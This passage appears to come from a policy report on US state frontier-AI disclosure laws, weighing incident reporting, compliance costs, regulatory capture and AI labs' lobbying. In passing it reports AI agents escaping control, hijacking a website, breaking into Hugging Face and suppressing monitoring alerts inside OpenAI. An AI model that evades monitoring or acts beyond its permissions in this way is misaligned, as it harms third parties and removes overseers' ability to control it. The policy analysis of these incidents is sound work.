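Some incidents also went undisclosed. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May in which agents had hijacked a German website. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has tested these figures.

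| Route | What the public learned from it |
|---|---|
| The victim's own detection | Hugging Face traced and stopped the intrusion |
| Voluntary disclosure | OpenAI's account of the attack and the METR and Redwood findings; further incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| Journalism | The German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May |
| State investigation under general law | The alleged total of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI |
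| SB 53 incident reports | Nothing so far |

The last row could be incomplete. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file their reports, describes the filing as confidential. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals every year, but only from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so the public cannot tell how many reports, if any, developers filed in 2026.

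A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but concludes that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well and have jobs that depend on how the law develops.

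### Enforcement through older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

He sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely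 foreseeable".

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single out one company over a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count differently, but the other remedies probably matter more. California is seeking stronger remedies than any SB 53 offers. It wants an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

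Four advocacy groups brought a wider case that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It alleges incidents including an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites news reports for these. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so private groups had to sue under another law.

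These cases could make labs more cautious about publishing. In its complaint, the state uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lab's lawyers may decide that it is safer not to write the next such report. This risk is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than most of the evidence from 2025, because a company that is legally required to report doesn't have to choose between candour and its defence in court.

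### What disclosure did in other industries

SB 53 is too new to evaluate statistically. Economists have studied disclosure laws in older industries for decades, and their results vary more than advocates usually admit.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display hygiene grades at the entrance. Government inspectors scored restaurants out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earned an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), compared restaurants before and after the change, using differences in when cities within the county adopted the rule. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to them. An A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5.7%, while a C lowered it by about 1%. Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

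Later research casts doubt on the last result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data and found that Southern California had an unusually large salmonella outbreak before grading began. Illness then fell in nearby counties without grades as well. The paper found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced food poisoning. Higher inspection scores are therefore weaker evidence of safer food than they seem, particularly as an inspector can be generous to a restaurant one point short of an A.

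Mines give a cleaner test. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published the same records online, so the law only changed who was likely to see them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the commission. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners ran their mines more carefully and didn't just improve their paperwork.

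Calorie labels did much less. New York City required chain restaurants to put calorie counts on their menus in 2008. *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (Brian Elbel and colleagues, 2009) used receipts and survey answers from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in poorer parts of the city and in Newark, which had no such rule. About 28% of the New Yorkers who noticed the labels said the labels had influenced them, but the study detected no change in the calories people bought.

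Disclosure can even do harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states. It found that providers shifted operations toward healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the published rates, and that publication left sicker patients worse off overall.

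### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

In the restaurant and mine cases, someone outside the company produced much of the information, the results were easy to compare, and they reached people who could cost the company money. Calorie labels were accurate and easy to compare, but customers didn't act on them. SB 53 is weak on nearly all of these conditions.

| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | American mines | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
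|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider checks | County inspectors | Federal inspectors | Labs test themselves; outside evaluation is optional |
| Results are comparable | One score and a letter grade | Numbers of citations and injuries | Each lab chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Information reaches people who will act | Diners at the door | Investors | Public documents, but confidential incident reports |
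| Harm is frequent enough to count | Regular inspections | Injuries every year | No catastrophe yet; most smaller incidents are not reportable |

Without an outside check, AI labs can also make their disclosures look better, as hospitals did with their surgery figures. Hospitals had to turn patients away to do this, but a lab can choose an easier test or, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a convenient reading of its own rules. Illinois's audits won't make one lab's plan comparable with another's.

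Investors are the most promising audience. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in 2026, and buyers might react to a report of a dangerous incident much as mining investors did to mine-safety records. The mining law suggests that showing investors existing information can have a measurable effect at little cost. But a mine's owner pays for many of its injuries, through compensation and lost work, whereas a lab might pay for only a small part of the damage from an AI catastrophe. Its investors would then have less reason to demand caution.

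The incident reports most resemble the mining records, because they describe events rather than plans. But California's annual totals will cover only incidents that meet the law's high threshold, and they will be anonymous, so an investor who reads that a company lost control of a model won't know which company's shares to sell. Naming the developers, and counting escapes like the one in July even when nobody is hurt, would bring the law closer to the conditions under which disclosure made mines safer.

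## Who bears the cost, and whether it keeps rivals out

A disclosure law protects the leading labs from competition only if it imposes a cost that is minor for them but large enough to change what some smaller rival does. In late 2026, it is hard to find a rival in that position. The developers subject to all the requirements of the state laws are the leaders themselves and one or two challengers with very wealthy parent companies.

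### Which companies the laws cover

No official list of covered companies is available, and developers rarely reveal how much computing power they use, so any count is partly guesswork. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide written in mid-2025 while the bill was pending, listed only two developers publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2026 New York opened a registration portal for large developers, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must use it.

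Google has almost certainly passed the computing threshold too. Meta probably has, though it hasn't given a figure for its newest models. All five companies, or their parents, have revenues far above $500 million. A count of four or five is consistent with National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, which estimates that the Illinois law would cover "only a handful" of developers today. New York officials should have a firmer number after the registration deadline of January 1, 2027.

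| Group | Examples | Own model above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates? | Duties under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, probably Meta | Yes, or very likely | Yes | All |
| Technology companies better known for other products | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Undisclosed | Yes | All, from their first model above the line |
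| Second-tier labs | Mistral, Cohere | None known | Apparently not in 2025 | None yet |
| Well-funded labs with few sales | Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | No | Basic report and incident notices, once above the line |
| Chinese technology groups | Alibaba, ByteDance | Undisclosed | Yes | All, once above the line |
| Chinese specialist labs | DeepSeek | None known | Undisclosed | None yet |
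| Companies that adapt other developers' models | Many software firms | No | Varies | None |

**Second-tier labs** sell models to some of the same customers as the leaders, so a rule that raises rivals' costs would be most likely to hurt them. At present the American laws cost them nothing. Cohere's annualised revenue was about $100 million in May 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). That is a fifth of the $500 million threshold, and if Cohere trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before its revenue passed that level, it would have to file only the basic report and incident notices. Mistral has less protection at home because the EU's rules have no revenue test.

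Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. It could train a very powerful model and still escape most of SB 53's duties, because they depend on revenue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that a developer's affiliates could include major investors, and that their revenue would then count. But SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so an ordinary minority stake shouldn't make an investor an affiliate.

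**Open-weight developers** have no separate exemption and are subject to the same thresholds as other developers. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half the American one. An open-weight developer could therefore have released one of that year's strongest downloadable models without having any obligations under California's law.

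Chinese developers are further below the American computing threshold than their models' quality suggests. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek's later models are larger, but even one trained with ten times as much computing power would be exempt.

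In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three trade associations that wanted SB 53 amended complained about this gap. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the bill should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. They gave DeepSeek as their example. Newsom's expert group had made the same point in its June 2025 report.

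The associations, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, thought the bill exempted too many small developers, which is nearly the reverse of the capture argument. Removing the size test would have raised costs for the small developers that critics of regulatory capture want to protect.

**Companies that adapt existing models** mostly fall outside the laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an AI application doesn't make a business a developer, but it advises companies that fine-tune models to check more closely whether they are covered. SB 53 probably doesn't cover most of them, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that spends $1 million adapting someone else's model stays far below the threshold.

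Legislators could change this by covering models that a developer fine-tunes with more than 15% of the original training compute, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes. The paper estimates that this much compute would cost over $15 million for a model at the American threshold, and concludes that only large organisations could afford it. Many venture-backed start-ups could raise $15 million, so the proposal would cover smaller companies than the paper suggests, unless the revenue test still exempted them.

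Adapters may bear some indirect costs. National Law Review expects the Illinois law to change vendor contracts and the checks businesses make before buying AI. A large customer might ask a small software company for documents that only the model's developer can supply. Nobody has estimated these costs.

### What the documents cost

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The closest figure is for New York's RAISE Act, and it comes from an opponent of the bill, Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading AI models to estimate, from the text of the Act, how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year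 burden as roughly one full-time employee.

A language model's estimate is weak evidence, but this one probably overstates the paperwork because it is based on the June 2025 bill, which required outside audits that the final law does not. The hourly rate would also have to be very high for the cost to matter. Rinehart's other study of compliance costs lists contract web engineers at $395 an hour, well above its $100.61 for lawyers. Even at the engineers' rate, the first year would cost between about $420,000 and $1.1 million.

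*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a federal rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, which works out to about 333 hours each for 15 companies or 1,000 hours each for five. Rinehart also asked AI models for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year.

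The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Her business was unlikely to be covered by the rule, but her estimate is within the range for RAISE.

The official cost estimates for the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, rather than general-purpose models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company selling a high-risk system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for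 one high-risk system. Renda and others replied that this assumed the company had no quality management system already. European legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after these estimates, and no comparable official figure for them is known.

There is no known cost estimate for the Illinois audits either. If ten auditors each worked 500 hours at $500 an hour, an audit would cost $2.5 million, more than the highest figure for RAISE. The company's own staff would also spend time answering the auditors' questions, and the first audits would probably take longer than later ones.

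| Rule | Source of the estimate | Method | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None known | – | – |
| RAISE, June 2025 bill | Rinehart | AI models read the bill | 1,070–2,810 hours at first, then 280–1,600 a year |
| Proposed federal quarterly reports | Bureau of Industry and Security | The agency's own estimate, for up to 15 companies | 333 hours a year if there are 15 companies |
| The same | Rinehart | AI models acted as compliance officers | 280–1,140 hours in the first year |
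| The same | Wan | An executive's estimate | $570,000–$815,500 a year |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Renda and colleagues | Study for the Commission | €193,000–€330,000 at first, then about €71,400 a year |
| Illinois audits | None known | Invented example: 5,000 hours at $500 | $2.5 million a year |

Complying with several states' frontier laws needn't multiply these costs, because the three laws ask for much the same documents. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to match all three, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses and might drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take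 Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave no figures, and his examples came from other kinds of law, such as age verification.

The filings recur, however. New York requires large developers to renew their registration every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change. They must also file a summary of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they agree to another schedule. Each developer pays a share of the supervising office's budget. Because only four or five companies pay, each share could exceed the cost of the paperwork.

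### What the testing and security behind them cost

Writing a safety framework costs little compared with doing the work it describes. Testing a model for weapons knowledge requires specialists, and protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service costs far more than that testing.

OpenAI has given the most direct account of these costs. In August 2026 it said that stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that they "require meaningful compute", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It had paused some internal work on its Astra model until better security controls were ready. OpenAI published no figure, and it had a reason to emphasise the expense, because its agents had just broken into another company and it wanted to show it was taking the problem seriously.

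A rough calculation suggests the claim is plausible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital. If a $4 billion cluster lasts four years, it loses about $19 million in value each week. Leaving it idle for two weeks would waste about $38 million, at least 30 times the highest estimate for a year of RAISE paperwork. A pause could cost less than this because a lab would normally find other work for the chips, but the lab might also lose sales to a rival that released its model first.

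Little of this expense comes from SB 53, which lets each company decide how much testing to do. If a lab would have done the testing anyway, the law adds only the cost of producing the documents. If the lab would otherwise have cut its testing, the law costs it the money it would have saved, and the whole purpose of the law is to prevent such cuts. The stronger rules that OpenAI was requesting from California, however, would impose the larger costs on every covered developer.

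The next table compares the cost of the documents and the audit with that of a hypothetical safety team of 50 people earning $400,000 each. It takes its estimate of $100 million for a training run at the American threshold from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Other estimates are fairly close, and *SB 53 FAQs* cites one of $70 million for mid-2024.

| Cost | Amount | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $47 billion in revenue |
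|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year documents, highest RAISE estimate | $1.1 million | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Yearly audit, invented example | $2.5 million | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Safety team, invented example | $20 million | 20% | 4% | 0.04% |

These costs are a bigger burden for a smaller company, but one that can pay $100 million for a training run can pay another $1.1 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserts that compliance would cost a small fraction of what developers spend on building their models. That looks right for documents and audits, but doubtful for a law that dictates how much testing or security a lab needs.

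The cost of the documents will also shrink relative to the cost of training a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of training programmes for the strongest 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, which would bring it above $1 billion a run by 2027. The cost of chips keeps far more companies out of the frontier than the cost of writing a safety framework does.

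### Whether growing firms could stay under the line

A developer that passes $500 million in revenue takes on most of the duties at once. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a worry that this "regulatory cliff" will encourage companies to keep a model's training just under 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue below $500 million.

Public companies avoid crossing regulatory thresholds when enough money is at stake. Many American securities rules apply only once the shares held by outside investors exceed a certain value. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu showed in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024) that unusually many companies stay just below these thresholds. From this they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value.

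An AI lab has much less reason to keep its revenue below the threshold. At a 20% profit margin, $1.1 million of paperwork equals the profit on $5.5 million of sales, so a lab with revenue between $500 million and $505.5 million would make slightly less profit than if it had stopped at $500 million. A lab whose revenue doubles every year would be in that range for about six days. Even if the law forced it to spend $20 million more on testing, the range would extend only to about $600 million, and the lab would pass through it in just over three months.

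A fast-growing lab also gets extra time, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A lab that earned $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not owe the full duties until January 2028. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, since affiliates' revenues count together.

Staying under the computing threshold would be easier. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would probably be almost as good as one trained with 10^26, and state officials would largely have to rely on the developer's own calculations. But a lab could do this for only a year or so if it wanted to compete with developers whose training runs keep growing several times larger. Giving up the frontier to save $1 million makes little sense, though it could make sense if the duties became much heavier.

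The sudden increase in obligations at the revenue threshold matters most for companies that grow slowly. A lab stuck at $520 million in revenue with thin profits would feel the cost of an audit every year. No such lab is known to exist, but one could emerge by 2028.

### Whether rising computing use will bring in more firms

Only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One developer can release several such models a year, so 30 models could come from six companies.

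Falling computing prices will still bring in newcomers. Epoch AI found in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips had been doubling about every two and a half years. If that continues, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost about $25 million in five years, and many more companies will count as frontier developers. Most of them will have less than $500 million in revenue, though, and will only have to file the basic report and incident notices. The full duties will mainly spread to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, which are large enough not to need protection from Anthropic.

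That prediction depends on legislators not changing the revenue test. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the danger that they will "scope creep" and notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The Assembly committee expected that the department might propose tests based on what a model can do, because developers keep learning to build powerful models with less computing power. A capability test could cover a small lab with one very strong model, but the legislature would have to pass it.

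So far both states have changed their thresholds in ways that exempt more companies, the opposite of what the leading labs would want if they meant these laws to burden start-ups. New York's June 2025 bill would have covered any developer that had spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all its models, whatever its revenue. The amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up that has spent $150 million on training and sold almost nothing was a large developer under the old definition but is not one now. California raised its own revenue threshold fivefold before SB 53 passed.

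### What regulation did to competition elsewhere

No known study has measured how an AI transparency law affects market entry or market share. The laws are too new, and four or five covered companies are too few for ordinary statistics. Economists have begun to model AI regulation. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), for instance, considers how rules affect the layers of companies between a model's developer and its users. Such work can show how a rule might change the market but not whether SB 53 has changed it, so the best measurements come from other laws.

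Critics of AI rules often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors. The sites tended to drop smaller companies and keep Google and Facebook.

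Concentration among these suppliers rose by 17% on a standard index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. For example, four companies with 25% each score 2,500, while one with 40% and three with 20% each score 2,800, which is 12% higher. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

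Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, halving their number also means losing some that would have become popular.

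These studies are good evidence that a privacy law can hurt small companies, and they are a reason to worry about applying AI rules to every developer. But their findings apply poorly to SB 53, because the GDPR covered small firms as well as large ones, with only minor exemptions. An app that earns a few thousand dollars a year can't afford even a modest legal bill, and its developer may withdraw it. The American AI laws don't cover such businesses, and anyone training a model above the threshold has already spent roughly $100 million.

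In the website study, website owners had reason to prefer well-known suppliers because the owners could be held partly responsible for a supplier's violation. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a lab with a published framework and an audit to an exempt start-up with neither. The start-up would then save money through the exemption but lose the customer. But SB 53 doesn't make customers liable for a developer's failures, and the start-up could respond by voluntarily publishing a framework, at a cost of perhaps $1 million.

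French labour law is a closer comparison because it exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees from many duties, including creating a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many stopped growing at 49 employees. For firms above the threshold, the duties cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The study found that small firms gained most, while workers lost most and large firms also lost.

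An exemption can therefore put the cost on larger companies and help smaller ones, as Anthropic says it does. But the French arrangement cost the economy around 3.4% of national output in the study's main estimate, partly because productive firms stayed too small. The same is unlikely to happen with American AI labs at present, because the paperwork takes only about 0.2% of revenue at the threshold and a successful lab outgrows that threshold in weeks. The risk would be greater if Congress kept a sharp revenue threshold and attached to it the costly testing, security and waiting periods that the leading labs now propose.

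## What a lab's conduct reveals about its motives

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits all three explanations equally well. A lab would want the law if it feared a race to the bottom, expected the law to hurt its rivals more, or hoped to avoid something stricter. The endorsement therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how other conduct could reveal more than endorsing SB 53 does. Suppose the three motives start out equally likely, and that a lab would endorse SB 53 with a probability of 90% if it wanted to stop a race, 80% if it wanted to burden its rivals and 90% if it wanted to forestall stronger rules. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement barely changes the probabilities of the motives, from 33% each to about 35%, 31% and 35%. If the lab also supports a strict state law, which it would do with a probability of 60%, 40% or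 10% under the three motives, the probabilities become about 57%, 34% and 9%.

The motives can also coexist, since a company's chief executive, lobbyists and shareholders may support the same bill for different reasons.

### What each motive predicts

A fourth possible motive is reputation. A lab needs researchers to join it, businesses to trust its products, investors to buy its shares and officials to leave it alone. Supporting regulation might help with all of this, even if the regulation changes nothing. A lab with this motive would care most about conduct that these groups can see.

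| | Stopping a race | Burdening rivals | Forestalling | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small firms | Exempt firms far from the frontier, but cover any lab that could catch up | Few exemptions, or a threshold just below the nearest challengers | Little interest, unless exemptions help a mild law pass | Generous exemptions, which are popular |
| Costly audits | Support, if rivals face them too | Support, if the lab already does the work and its rivals don't | Oppose, or accept only to avoid something worse | Support once opposition looks bad |
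| Preemption | A floor, or a ceiling only with a strong federal law | Little objection to a patchwork, which costs small firms relatively more | A ceiling, even with a weak federal law | Whatever attracts the least criticism |
| Political spending | Candidates who want strict rules for every lab | Candidates whose rules would fall hardest on challengers | Candidates who want light rules or a ceiling | Well-publicised gifts, which stop if they become embarrassing |
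| Action without a law | Small steps alone, large ones only with rivals | Steps that are cheap for the lab, then a request to make them compulsory | Just enough to make a law seem unnecessary | Visible steps, often after bad publicity |

Exemptions for smaller companies count against the simplest version of the capture argument. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, which exempts most smaller companies. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, objected that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none, but start-ups below the revenue threshold don't have to buy an audit.

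The spending test in Anthropic's federal proposal, which would cover well-funded labs with little revenue, is harder to interpret. A company might include these labs to stop a race, since they could catch up and cut corners, or to burden rivals that could catch up and take its customers.

Support for the Illinois audits is little better as evidence of the labs' motives, because the audits probably weren't much of a burden for the leading labs. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, said that the requirements mirrored what leading developers already did voluntarily, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted.

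### The Massachusetts split

A Massachusetts proposal divided the labs that had agreed on Illinois. In July 2026 the state Senate added rules for frontier AI to an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to that bill, goes well beyond a yearly check of whether a lab has followed its own plan:

- A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would cover its released models and any internal model that was materially more capable, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.
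- At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator would make its own assessment of the catastrophic risks. It would have access to the lab's most capable models and would say publicly whether it disagreed with the lab's report.
- The state's Attorney General would set qualifications for evaluators and look into licensing them. The office could also publish ratings of how rigorous they were.

Under the Massachusetts bill, the state couldn't use an evaluator's findings to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Anthropic called the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the risks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection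 and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The direct cost probably doesn't explain the split. If each evaluation cost $2.5 million, the price of the hypothetical Illinois audit, a lab evaluated every 120 days would pay about $7.5 million a year, less than 0.02% of $47 billion in revenue. Delay is a more serious objection. The amendment doesn't make any release wait for an evaluation, but the work could occupy the people who test new models, and a lab might postpone a release if it expected a critical report.

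OpenAI accepted the Illinois law and resisted the next state's stronger one, as we would expect if it were trying to forestall stricter rules. However, a company that simply wanted uniform rules would have done the same. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills three weeks after Ryan's article, which doesn't fit forestalling well.

Anthropic gave support that a lab would not give under the forestalling explanation. But its policy already called for regular risk reports, so it would have had less to change than a rival that didn't publish them. Its support is still evidence against forestalling, though its October draft bill weakens that evidence because the bill would probably have displaced much of what Anthropic had praised in Massachusetts.

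Supporting the safeguards has not yet burdened Anthropic either. Governor Maura Healey left them out of her version of the bill, and she and the House still had to agree to them. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported in mid-November that legislators had until January 5, 2027 to finish the economic development bill and others like it, and felt no urgency about doing so.

### Political money

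Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Public First favours stricter rules, and Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reporters often call them Anthropic's and OpenAI's networks, but much of the money came from individuals.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Available for election campaigns? |
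|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Other Anthropic employees | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $1.2 million or $2.15 million | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | Personal and company | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |

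A super PAC can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, whereas Public First Action is a nonprofit that can't make campaigning its main activity. Two accounts of the same filings differ on how much Anthropic's employees gave. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* says they gave $2.15 million on top of Amodei's gift. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) says Amodei and five employees gave just over $2.2 million in total.

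#### Anthropic and Public First Action

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift in February, it listed opposition to preemption, unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, among the priorities it was funding. It denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and asked for ways to slow or block dangerous models. The gifts went to a group that wanted stronger rules than Anthropic already had to follow, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic endorsed transparency rules to forestall stronger ones.

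Neither gift could go toward elections, but a gift for public education can still help a campaign indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind usually keeps its political spending below half of its total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could therefore spend nearly $40 million from other donors on politics. It had plenty of other donors. Before Anthropic's second gift, the group said it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

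Anthropic didn't mention the restriction on its first gift until a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. News outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and the article argues that this assumption made Public First look like a credible opponent for Leading the Future. By staying silent, Anthropic got some of the political influence of a campaign donor without being one, though this doesn't show that it set out to mislead anyone.

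#### Leading the Future and the Brockmans

Leading the Future's conduct is much easier to explain as an attempt to forestall regulation. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has run ads supporting a national standard in place of state rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). But the group's conduct is uncertain evidence of OpenAI's motives, because Andreessen Horowitz, which also funds the group, invests both in OpenAI and in many smaller companies whose interests in regulation differ from OpenAI's.

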